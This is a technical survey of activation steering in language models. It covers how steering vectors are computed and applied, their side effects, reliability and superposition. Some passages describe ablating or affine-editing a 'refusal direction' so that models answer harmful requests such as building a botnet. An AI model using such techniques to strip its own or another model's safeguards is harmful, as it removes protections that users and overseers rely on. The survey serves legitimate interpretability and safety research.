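# Activation steering of language models and its side effects

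## What activation steering is, and what counts as a side effect

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. Usually, a program adds a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the activations at one point inside the model. The model's trained parameters don't change, so an operator can turn steering on or off between requests or adjust its strength. Researchers have used steering to make models more truthful or less toxic, to change their tone and topic, and to make them refuse fewer requests.

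Prompting and fine-tuning are older, more familiar ways to control a model. Prompting changes the input text, and fine-tuning changes the model's parameters through further training. Steering requires access to the model's internals, so most published experiments use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the evidence on side effects dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes from models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the strongest commercial systems. The main difficulty is that a vector meant to change one behaviour usually changes others too.

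### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Current models compute these probabilities with a transformer, a network design that stacks many similar layers.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer by following a single token. The model looks up a starting list of numbers for the token, then each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. This running total is called the residual stream. Its length is fixed in any given model. The smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has 768 numbers per token, and the largest has 1,600. After the last layer, a matrix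 converts the total into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

Each layer makes two additions to the stream. Its attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. Its MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron", also "feed-forward network") works on one token at a time and consists of thousands of neurons. A neuron has a list of input weights, w_in, and a list of output weights, w_out. It measures how well the residual stream x matches w_in, puts the result through a simple nonlinear function g, and adds w_out to the stream in proportion. Summed over all the neurons u in the block:

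MLP(x) = Σ_u g(x · w_in,u) w_out,u

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that components in a standard transformer communicate across layers and positions only through the residual stream. So anything a program adds to the stream at one layer is available to every component in every later layer, including those unrelated to the behaviour the addition is meant to change.

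Training sets the weights in that formula, which hold what the model has learned and stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the model computes at a layer for each token of a text, so they change with the prompt. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known account of how MLP weights store knowledge. In this account, each neuron's input weights act as a key that detects a pattern in the text, and its output weights hold a value that makes certain next tokens more likely. MLP blocks contain about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters.

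### The operation, followed through one example

Steering changes an activation and leaves the weights alone. The basic operation is

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer for one token, usually the residual stream. The steering vector v has the same number of entries as h. The number α sets the steering strength. A larger positive α steers the model more strongly towards the behaviour, and a negative α steers it away. The rest of the model then runs with h' in place of h.

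Suppose an operator wants shorter answers. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered for what they call "minimal-answer tendency", among many other behaviours, in Gemma-3-4B, an open-weight Google model with 4 billion parameters and 34 layers. They ran the model on prompts that bring the behaviour out and on prompts that suppress it, and took the difference between the average activations as v. (Other recipes exist, and the next section compares them.)

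One of their test prompts contains a short passage about tardigrades, followed by questions about how long the animals are and how they survive drying out. The early layers process this text as usual. At layer 16, the program adds the scaled vector to the activation of every token, and the remaining layers compute with the changed activations. If the vector works, tokens that state the bare fact or end the answer become more likely, and tokens that would begin an explanation become less likely. The software then picks a token, and the program adds the same vector again when the model processes it. A small effect therefore accumulates, since the model also continues from the terse text it has already produced.

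A separate judge model then scored the answers on 67 behaviours, most of them on a scale from 1 to 4. As α rose from the bottom to the top of its usable range, the score for giving examples fell by 0.92 and the score for taking initiative fell by 0.90. These are large drops on a scale that spans three points, and the vector was not meant to change either behaviour.

The value of α means little outside its own experiment. Ong and colleagues scale v to unit length and multiply it by a layer-specific constant as well as α, so their usable strengths on this model never exceed 0.06. Other work adds the raw difference between activations and uses strengths of 1 or 2, sometimes more than 10.

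### The assumption that makes addition reasonable

The linear representation hypothesis is the usual justification for expecting that adding one fixed list of numbers will make a model concise. It holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. A feature is any property of the text or of the model's state that the model represents internally, such as sentiment or the language of a passage. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the current form of the hypothesis to work from 2022. The classic illustration comes from older models that assign a list of numbers to each word. In these models, "queen" minus "king" is close to "woman" minus "man", as if one direction stood for gender. If conciseness also has a direction, moving an activation along it should make the output more concise.

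The hypothesis has a strong form (all features are directions) and a weak form (some are). Steering a given behaviour requires only the weak form, as long as that behaviour is one of the features that are directions. Lee and colleagues argue that the weak form, as usually stated, is nearly impossible to refute, and that a claim about linearity has a definite meaning only for a specific model, layer, feature and dataset. Much of the literature they surveyed uses the hypothesis as a working assumption to justify its tools.

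The linear representation hypothesis is often accompanied by a second assumption, that features can be changed independently. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) write in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* that steering depends on this independence, and that changing one attribute might unpredictably alter others if representations were strongly nonlinear or spanned several concepts. But features can be linear without being independent. Conciseness and initiative could each have a direction, and the two directions could still point partly the same way or feed the same neurons in later layers. Side effects therefore don't refute the linear representation hypothesis, though they are evidence against the assumption that each direction can be moved by itself.

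### Where the method came from

The Plug and Play Language Model, a 2020 system, used a separate classifier to nudge a model's activations towards a chosen attribute and so control its text. The term "steering vector" came later, from Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They froze the smallest GPT-2 and used gradient descent to search for a vector that would make the model produce one particular sentence. They found one for nearly every sentence they tried. They then averaged the vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant-style reviews, subtracted one average from the other, and used the difference to flip the sentiment of new sentences.

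*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) computes a steering vector directly instead of searching for one. The method, activation addition, runs the model on two short prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts one set of activations from the other, and adds the scaled difference while the model processes a new prompt. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

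At about the same time, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, developed a similar technique to make models more truthful by shifting the outputs of a few selected attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) instead of the whole residual stream. On TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the technique raised the Alpaca model's share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) then named the wider field in *Representation Engineering*. They extended the approach to honesty, power-seeking, emotion and other high-level concepts, and also used the same internal directions to monitor a model, which they called "reading".

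These early papers show signs of side effects, although nobody had yet made them the main subject. Li and colleagues reported a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness, since a model that answers "I have no comment" to everything never states a falsehood but isn't helpful. Turner and colleagues described activation addition as preserving performance on other tasks, and on LLaMA-3-8B fluency did fall only slightly. On the older OPT model, however, their measure of disfluency rose from 8.9 to 13.8 while toxicity fell from 0.134 to 0.112.

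### Side effects and entanglement

A side effect is any change that steering causes in a behaviour or ability other than the target behaviour, which is the one it is meant to change. Side effects come from entanglement, which means that changing one behaviour inside a model also changes others. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) introduced the term in this sense for safety behaviours in *SteeringSafety*, and they apply it to fine-tuning as well as steering. Prompts have side effects too. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that six of the eight models they tested became less professional in everyday conversation when told to be friendly.

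The definition is open to dispute. A shorter answer has less space for examples, so an operator who asked for brevity might consider their loss part of the request. Cho and colleagues avoid some of these cases by counting a change as a side effect only when it goes against what the similarity of the words for the two behaviours would predict. By that rule, a model steered to be friendlier that also becomes more polite shows no side effect. The broader definition counts the politeness and lets the operator decide whether it matters. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on what anyone expected. The objection about brevity is also limited, because response length accounted for at most 19% of the effects on other behaviours across all the behaviours Ong and colleagues steered.

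A side effect does not have to be harmful. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) record each side effect as the unsteered score minus the steered score, so a positive number means damage and a negative one means improvement. Siu and colleagues square the changes, average them over all the untargeted tests and take the square root, so a ten-point gain and a ten-point loss count equally as entanglement. Their formula is suitable for measuring how precisely a method works, but a high score does not by itself show that steering made the model worse.

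Three kinds of side effect are worth keeping apart, and they correspond roughly to the groups in which Yang and colleagues arrange their tests.

**Steering can make the text worse**: repetitive, ungrammatical or incoherent. Subramani and colleagues saw this in 2022 when they steered "the taste is excellent!" towards negative sentiment. At strengths of 0.5 and 1 the sentence didn't change, at 1.5 the model repeated itself about a bitter taste, and at 2 it produced the fluent "the taste is unpleasant."

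**Lost ability** is a side effect in which the model gets more answers wrong, though its text may still read well. The size of the loss varies widely. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), steering a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to be "motivational" cut its accuracy to 36.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), steering Gemma-2-9B away from harmful output with an ordinary contrast-based vector lowered its MMLU accuracy from 72.06% to 70.77%.

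Steering can **change a behaviour unrelated to its target** while leaving the model fluent and competent. When Siu and colleagues steered three small models to reduce hallucination (the invention of facts), the models' agreement with political statements also shifted, by as much as 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another.

Worse text is the easiest side effect to notice and often the easiest to fix, because the operator can lower α. But the model's behaviour can still change at strengths that keep the text fluent. Ong and colleagues chose a range of strengths at which the text did not degenerate, and the model steered towards minimal answers still stopped giving examples and taking initiative. Someone who read a few outputs for fluency would miss this change, and would find it only by testing for it.

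### Overlap in the weights and overlap in the activations

Explanations of entanglement often describe a model's knowledge as "intertwined" without specifying whether the overlap is in the weights or the activations. Wang and colleagues, for instance, go from a model's vast number of parameters to its intertwined internal representations in a single sentence. The term "keys" is also used inconsistently. Geva and colleagues use it for weights in an MLP block, while *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the keys as activations. Overlap can occur in either the weights or the activations, with different consequences for steering.

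Two behaviours overlap in the activations when their directions are not perpendicular. Let v_A and v_B be the directions for the two behaviours, each of length one, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them. Adding αv_A moves the activation by αc along v_B. With α = 10 and c = 0.3, a push of 10 units towards behaviour A is also a push of 3 units towards B. This happens at the layer where the program adds the vector, before any later component acts. If the directions are perpendicular, c is zero and adding v_A does not move the activation along v_B at that layer.

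Two behaviours overlap in the weights when they rely on the same weights to process the activation in later layers. Suppose v_A and v_B are perpendicular, but one neuron in a later layer has input weights that match both. Steering along v_A changes how strongly that neuron responds, which changes a computation that behaviour B also relies on. Geva and colleagues offer some evidence that neurons are shared in this way. Graduate students who inspected 160 neurons in a 16-layer model found an average of 3.6 text patterns for each. This average probably overstates how many unrelated patterns share a neuron, since some of the patterns were closely related. For example, one neuron responded to military contexts and to phrases ending in "base" or "bases". A later section on superposition covers why a model would share its neurons and directions.

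The weights that two behaviours share are fixed, but whether they cause a side effect depends on the prompt. In the same 16-layer model, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and a shared neuron that is inactive both with and without steering contributes nothing to later layers. An operator can make a steering vector perpendicular to another direction that needs protection, which removes the overlap between the two at that layer. This does not change the downstream weights or any neurons that the two behaviours share.

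## How steering vectors are built and applied

Most researchers build a steering vector by computing a direction from activations on texts that show the target behaviour and texts that don't, much as Ong and colleagues did for minimal answers. They then try the vector at several layers and strengths on prompts set aside for this purpose, and keep the best setting. Published methods differ at each of these steps, and the differences affect how well a vector works.

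### From contrast pairs to activations

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced the now-standard method in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). They build each contrast pair from two copies of a multiple-choice question, each with a different answer letter appended. One question states that the model's developers want it to use more slang and asks whether it consents. The copy ending in "A" (yes) shows corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, and the copy ending in "B" (no) does not.

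The two texts differ in a single token, the answer letter, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels most of what they share but not the effect of the letter. If "A" were always the corrigible answer, the vector would partly encode the letter A. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) therefore shuffled the letters across questions when they tested the method in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*.

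The program records the residual stream at the answer letter. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) uses the last token because attention has by then brought in information from the whole question. A single run produces activations at every layer, so the researcher gets a candidate vector for each layer at once.

Other methods don't use the multiple-choice format. To find a direction for refusal, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, ran models on harmful and harmless requests and recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, just before the reply. The two sets of requests differ in topic as well as in whether the model refuses them, so subtracting one from the other removes less unrelated content than subtracting within matched pairs. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*,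 collected 72 responses that contain a concept and 72 that do not, and kept the activations of every token. Linear artificial tomography, a method from Zou and colleagues, puts each text in a template. As Bartoszcze and colleagues reproduce it, the template is an instruction to consider how much of a concept the text contains, and it stops just before the answer.

### Computing a direction from recorded activations

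The simplest direction is the difference-of-means vector. If P is the set of activations from texts that show the behaviour and N the set from texts that do not, then

v = (1/|P|) Σ_{h in P} h − (1/|N|) Σ_{h in N} h

Contrastive activation addition averages the differences within n pairs instead. With a(x, y) for the activation on question x with answer y appended, and y⁺ and y⁻ for the two answers,

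v = (1/n) Σ_i [a(x_i, y_i⁺) − a(x_i, y_i⁻)]

The two formulas give the same vector when both sets have the same size. Pairing is useful because it controls what differs between the texts.

Suppose a model had activations with only three entries, and a researcher recorded two contrast pairs:

| | Shows the behaviour | Does not show it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (6, 5, 3) | (2, 2, 2) | (4, 3, 1) |
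| Pair 2 | (4, 5, 5) | (2, 0, 6) | (2, 5, −1) |
| Average | (5, 5, 4) | (2, 1, 4) | (3, 4, 0) |

The steering vector v is (3, 4, 0). Its length is 5, so its unit vector is r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The differences from the two pairs have opposite third entries, which cancel in the average. Both differences still point in nearly the same direction as v, with cosines of 0.94 and 0.95.

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the direction along which a set of activations varies most:

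w = the unit vector that maximises Σ_i ((h_i − h̄) · w)²

where h̄ is the average of the set. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues apply this to the texts that show the behaviour. In the example, these two activations differ by (2, 0, −2), so w is (1, 0, −1) divided by √2, and its cosine with v is only 0.42. PCA has found how the positive texts differ from each other, which may have little to do with how they differ from the negative ones. Linear artificial tomography tries to avoid this by pairing activations at random, scaling each difference to length one, and taking the principal component of the differences. But about half of the random pairs join two texts from the same set. A principal component also has no sign, so Siu and colleagues check which end of it points towards the behaviour before they steer with it.

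A linear probe is a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart. With y = 1 for texts that show the behaviour, y = 0 for the others, and σ for the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, training finds the w that minimises

−(1/n) Σ_i [y_i log σ(h_i · w) + (1 − y_i) log(1 − σ(h_i · w))]

The classifier's weights w then serve as the steering vector. Sparse autoencoders, covered in a later section, supply directions from a dictionary learned in advance.

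### Vectors trained by gradient descent

All of these recipes compute a direction from activations and only afterwards find out what it does to the output. Gradient descent can optimise the output directly. A supervised steering vector w starts with arbitrary numbers, and training adjusts them, with the model's weights frozen, until the steered model assigns a high probability to example responses that show the behaviour. For a prompt x and a response with tokens y_1, y_2 and so on, it minimises

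−Σ_t log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}; h + w)

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with AxBench, trains one vector, w, to both detect and produce a concept. It computes a detection score a_i = max(0, h_i · w) from each token's activation h_i, averages the k highest scores in the text, and adds w to every activation, scaled by that average. The loss is the one above plus a penalty, λ Σ a_i over the tokens outside the top k, where λ is the penalty's weight. This pushes most detection scores towards zero, so w matches only a few tokens. After training, the operator chooses the strength at which to add w, as with any other steering vector.

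AxBench compares these methods on 500 concepts, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. A judge model gives each steered answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for containing the concept, addressing the instruction and fluency. The final score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any of them is zero. AxBench also measures detection, which is how often a method scores a text with the concept higher than a text without it, where chance is 0.5. The averages below cover two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

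| Recipe | Detection (0.5 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |

The probe detects concepts as well as the difference of means does, but steers less than half as well. A direction can separate two sets of texts even if later layers don't use it to produce the behaviour. The ranking of methods also depends on the task. PCA does poorly in this comparison, but it was among the best methods when Siu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B to invent fewer facts. PCA and contrastive activation addition each improved accuracy by about 50% on that task, but steering largely failed on the Gemma and Qwen models they tested.

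The last row of the table needs a correction. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a steering vector with the same kind of loss and scored 0.663 at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, where AxBench had reported 0.072. They drew a random steering strength at each training step, which they say made training much more stable, and tuned the other settings over 72 runs. Training details therefore seem to matter at least as much as the choice of method.

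Their own method, RePS, trains on preferences. For each instruction x it uses an ordinary response y and a response yᶜ that contains the concept. Training teaches the vector to favour yᶜ when the program adds it and y when the program removes it:

Δ⁺ = (β⁺/|yᶜ|) log p(yᶜ | x; added) − (1/|y|) log p(y | x; added)

Δ⁻ = (β⁻/|y|) log p(y | x; removed) − (1/|yᶜ|) log p(yᶜ | x; removed)

loss = −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻)

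Here |y| is the length of a response in tokens. The factor β⁺ is the larger of 1 and log p(y | x) − log p(yᶜ | x), computed with the unsteered model, and β⁻ is the same with the responses swapped. Each factor gives extra weight to the preferred response when the unsteered model would be unlikely to produce it. An earlier preference method, BiPO, held the steered model close to the unsteered one. Wu and colleagues suspect that this made drastic steering impossible, because the unsteered model is very unlikely to, for example, mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming.

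On the AxBench tasks, vectors trained with BiPO scored between 0.17 and 0.22, and vectors trained with RePS scored between 0.61 and 0.89. RePS clearly outperformed the simpler loss on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models (0.892 against 0.788 in one case), but only slightly outperformed it on Gemma-3-27B (1.269 against 1.228). Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models and found that, for the same effect on the target, trained interventions also tend to have milder side effects than those computed without training.

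### Adding, removing and resetting a component

The program can use a steering vector to change an activation in several ways. Addition, h' = h + αv, moves every activation by the same amount, however strongly it already represents the behaviour.

Directional ablation removes whatever the activation contains along the direction. For a unit vector r,

h' = h − (h · r) r

The activation h has a component of h · r along r, and subtracting (h · r)r from h removes it. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues used this operation, called ablation, to stop models from refusing harmful requests. They ablated the refusal direction, which separates requests a model refuses from those it answers, and refusals returned when they added the vector back. Siu and colleagues tested an implementation that ablates at every layer and on the output of each attention and MLP block. Otherwise, a later block could write the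 component back into the residual stream.

Affine editing moves the component to a chosen reference value instead of zero. If μ⁻ is the average activation on texts that do not show the behaviour, then

h' = h − (h · r) r + (μ⁻ · r) r + αv

The first two terms are the ablation. The third restores the component to its average for texts without the behaviour, and the fourth adds the steering vector, scaled by the operator's choice of α. The component stays at that average when α = 0 and reaches the average for texts with the behaviour when α = 1.

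In the three-dimensional example, the average component along r is 2 for texts without the behaviour and 7 for texts with it. Suppose the model computes h = (4, 2, 7) while answering a new prompt. Its component along r is 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.

| Operation | Steered activation | Component along r |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 2, 7) | 4 |
| Addition, α = 1 | (7, 6, 7) | 9 |
| Addition, α = −1 | (1, −2, 7) | −1 |
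| Directional ablation | (1.6, −1.2, 7) | 0 |
| Affine editing, α = 0 | (2.8, 0.4, 7) | 2 |
| Affine editing, α = 1 | (5.8, 4.4, 7) | 7 |

Adding or subtracting the vector moves this activation past the corresponding average, because it started between the two averages. Ablation sets the component to 0, which is lower than in any ordinary text in the example. Even the two texts without the behaviour had components of 2.8 and 1.2.

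Marshall and colleagues argue that this happens in real models too. Typical activations lie far from the zero vector, and a behaviour is rarely absent by default, so setting its component to zero is arbitrary. Ablating the refusal direction in an RWKV model, a recurrent network rather than a transformer, made it respond to a harmful request with strings of digits and symbols. Affine editing at α = 0 produced a fluent answer to the same request.

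They also compared affine editing with addition on Llama 3 8B. With addition at α = 1, the model refused even a harmless request for advice on changing careers, but at α = 0, where addition does nothing, it still refused to help build a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). With affine editing, it answered both requests at α = 0 and refused both at α = 1. Across a wider set of prompts, affine editing controlled refusal imperfectly and worked best slightly outside that range, at α = −0.5 and 1.5. It suits an operator who wants to hold a behaviour at one level for every prompt, while addition suits one who wants to make the behaviour more or less likely but still let it depend on the prompt. A later section covers some newer methods that rotate the activation or vary the strength from token to token.

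### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the strength

Researchers usually choose which layer to steer by testing many. Panickssery and colleagues steered at every layer of two Llama 2 models and found the largest effects at about layer 13 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter model and at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the 13-billion-parameter model. The best layers were similar for all seven behaviours they tested. Tan and colleagues also chose layer 13 for the smaller Llama model, and layer 21 of 40 for Qwen-1.5-14B.

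Steering at too early a layer fails because the model has not yet computed the property that the vector represents. When Panickssery and colleagues plotted activations from their refusal pairs in two dimensions, refusing and complying answers overlapped at layer 9 of the smaller model and formed separate clusters at layer 10. Most behaviours became separable about a third of the way through the layers. At a very late layer, few layers remain to turn the change into different text. In AxBench, the difference-of-means vector for Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, scored 0.297 at layer 10 and 0.178 at layer 20. Marshall and colleagues report that a badly chosen layer produces either no effect or nonsense. Siu and colleagues therefore search only between 25% and 80% of a model's depth.

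Methods also differ in which tokens they add the vector to. Panickssery and colleagues add it to every token after the user's prompt, Tan and colleagues only to the last token, and Marshall and colleagues to every token, including those in the prompt. Adding the same vector at the same α to more tokens is a larger intervention, which is another reason strengths from different papers are hard to compare.

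As strength rises, the target behaviour usually becomes more pronounced, but the text eventually gets worse. This is partly because each attention and MLP block first rescales the residual stream to a standard size, so a longer steering vector reduces the share left for everything else. If an activation is ten times as long as v and perpendicular to it, αv makes up 1% of the squared length of their sum at α = 1, half at α = 10, and 90% at α = 30. At α = 30, the later layers receive nearly the same signal for every token, regardless of the text.

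In AxBench, each increase in steering strength made answers less relevant to the instruction for every method. Steering more strongly at the later layers made the concept steadily more prominent, but at the earlier layers its prominence peaked and then declined. Panickssery and colleagues found that quality fell at large multipliers, according to both GPT-4 and human readers, so they restricted the range of multipliers they used.

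How researchers choose the layer and strength affects the side effects. If they score only the target behaviour, they select the setting with the largest effect on it, whatever else changes. AxBench guards against this by including relevance and fluency in the score. Siu and colleagues try whole-number strengths from −3 to 3 and discard any setting that shifts the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by a KL divergence of more than 0.1. Both checks catch a model that has broken down, but not one that stays fluent while its other behaviours change.

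### How reliably a vector changes its own target

The first results for contrastive activation addition were averages over test questions, and most showed behavior shifting in the intended direction. On Llama 2 13B, applying the hallucination vector at a strength of 1 raised the average probability of the hallucinated answer from 0.54 to 0.78, and a strength of −1 lowered it to 0.42. Adding the vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) instead lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60.

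Tan and colleagues tested steering on individual questions from 40 datasets, using two models and seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they measured the gap between the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour and its score for the other answer at each strength, then fitted a line to the results. A positive slope means that the vector works on that question. In several datasets, the slope was negative for nearly half of the questions, so steering pushed the model away from the intended behaviour on those questions.

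Some of the variation came from the answer format. On one corrigibility dataset the vector worked better when the corrigible answer was B, and on a self-awareness dataset it worked better when the matching answer was A, even though the letters had been shuffled. The letters and the choice between "Yes" and "No" explained much of the variation for some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained for others. The same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer on both models, which suggests that steerability depends more on the behaviour, or on how the dataset captures it, than on the particular model.

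Vectors also lost some of their effect when Tan and colleagues added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with both prompts. This is a problem because people often want to steer a model toward behaviour it would not show by itself. A change of language seems to matter less. Yang and colleagues found that vectors built for English often kept their effect on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

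Tan and colleagues suggested that the failures might occur because the datasets are too small or of poor quality, because the behaviour doesn't lie along a single direction, or because one label covers several behaviours that the model represents separately. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested the role of training data on Llama 2 7B with 36 of these multiple-choice datasets. Vectors computed from 5 to 30 examples varied widely with the choice of examples, while those computed from 200 to 500 were almost identical (cosine similarities above 0.99). Steering was still unreliable with the larger samples. With 250 examples, it moved about a third of the test questions the wrong way, and between 3% and 50% in individual datasets.

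Rewriting the examples did not help much either. Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven prompt formats, which varied in whether the text already contained the answer and whether it included instructions or worked examples, and no format was clearly better. But vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Two nearly perpendicular vectors can therefore work about equally well on the target behaviour, and they could easily have different side effects.

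Two properties of the recorded activations did predict success. The first was agreement, meaning how closely the difference within each contrast pair lines up with the final vector (measured by the cosines of 0.94 and 0.95 in the three-dimensional example). The second was separation, meaning whether the two sets of activations overlap along the steering direction. Where the pairs disagreed or the sets overlapped, steering had smaller effects and went wrong more often. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same datasets, Braun (2026) concludes that a constant shift is too simple for a behaviour that the model does not represent along one line. Both properties can be computed before any steering, so they can warn of problems with little computation. The evidence for them comes from one older model answering multiple-choice questions.

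Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, place the cause in the later layers. They measured how strongly the output of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reacts to small changes in the steering vector, and found a few "sharp" directions that produce very large reactions, which vary erratically from prompt to prompt. Formally, these directions are the leading eigenvectors of the matrix of second derivatives of a loss with respect to v. Only 1% to 5% of a typical vector's squared length lay along them, but steering with that part alone pushed 53% to 100% of inputs the wrong way, across 36 combinations of model, task and layer.

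Their remedy is to subtract the part of the vector that lies along the 15 sharpest directions e_1 to e_15:

v' = v − Σ_i (v · e_i) e_i

The resulting vector points in almost the same direction as the original, with a cosine similarity above 0.974, and barely changes the probabilities of the first generated token. In longer generated text, it outperformed the original in all 25 conditions tested. This account is compatible with Braun's because a vector can be a poor average of inconsistent pairs and also contain a small component that later layers amplify unpredictably.

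Azizi and colleagues also found that on three of their four tasks, the ordinary vector had the wrong sign at most layers, so adding it weakened the intended behaviour. But they computed each vector from only 20 contrast pairs, and Braun and colleagues found that vectors built from so few pairs depend heavily on which examples are drawn. Some of the wrong signs may therefore come from small samples, and an experiment with several hundred pairs per task could show how many. Azizi and colleagues also count an input as a failure if the unwanted token is more probable than the wanted one under steering, while Tan and Braun count a question only if steering worsened the model's preference.

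## How a model packs many concepts into shared neurons and directions

Even a vector that reliably changes its target behaviour can change others, because a model has no separate place for each thing it represents. The standard explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Earlier papers had speculated about this, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) set out the version that later work mostly relies on. In late 2026 several researchers disputed this account of neurons. If they are right, operators should expect different side effects.

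### More features than dimensions

An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, so at most 4,096 directions can all be perpendicular to one another. A model trained on a large part of the internet has far more people, places, idioms and grammatical patterns to represent. But if the directions only need to be almost perpendicular, the number that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The features then interfere with one another, so when one is present, others also appear slightly present.

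Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained one to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The features differed in importance, and the researchers varied their sparsity, or how often each feature was absent. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it kept four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

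Two features stored in opposite directions interfere harmlessly as long as they don't occur together. If one has the value 1, the reading for the other is −1, which the ReLU turns into zero. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.31, so a feature with the value 1 produces a reading of 0.31 for each neighbour, even when that neighbour is absent. The arrangement introduces this error but lets the network keep the fifth feature.

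The same reasoning applies at any size. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) writes an activation as a sum of feature directions f_i, each multiplied by the feature's current value a_i:

h = Σ_i a_i f_i

If every direction has length one, reading feature i along its own direction gives

f_i · h = a_i + Σ_{j≠i} a_j (f_i · f_j)

The first term is the true value and the sum is the interference. Only active features contribute to the sum, so sparsity keeps it small. If two features occur independently, each on one token in a thousand, they occur together on one token in a million. Even a hundred active features would add little interference if their directions were random. In 4,096 dimensions, each would contribute about 1/64, some positive and some negative, so the total would typically be about 0.16, compared with a true value of 1.

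It is still uncertain how far this describes real language models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their small models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

### What a push along one direction does to the others

As with the two overlapping behaviours in the first section, steering along a unit vector v shifts the reading along another unit direction w by α(v · w), the steering strength times the cosine between them. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or 1/64. A push of length 8 then has these effects:

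| Direction w | Cosine with v | Shift in its reading |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly perpendicular | 0 | 0 |
| Random (typical size) | 0.016 | 0.125 |
| Related concept | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Close relative | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| The target itself | 1 | 8 |

Whether a shift matters depends on how large the reading normally is. If a feature reads 4 when present and 0 when absent, a shift of 0.125 is negligible, but a shift of 2.4 moves an absent feature's reading more than halfway to the value it has when present.

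These numbers also help show whether a measured cosine is larger than chance would produce. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses the same formula as a baseline for models with 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions, where the standard deviation of random cosines is 0.016 to 0.020. In Gemma-3 12B, vectors built from three different kinds of cue in the prompt had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, far above that baseline. A vector for a fourth cue did not line up with them.

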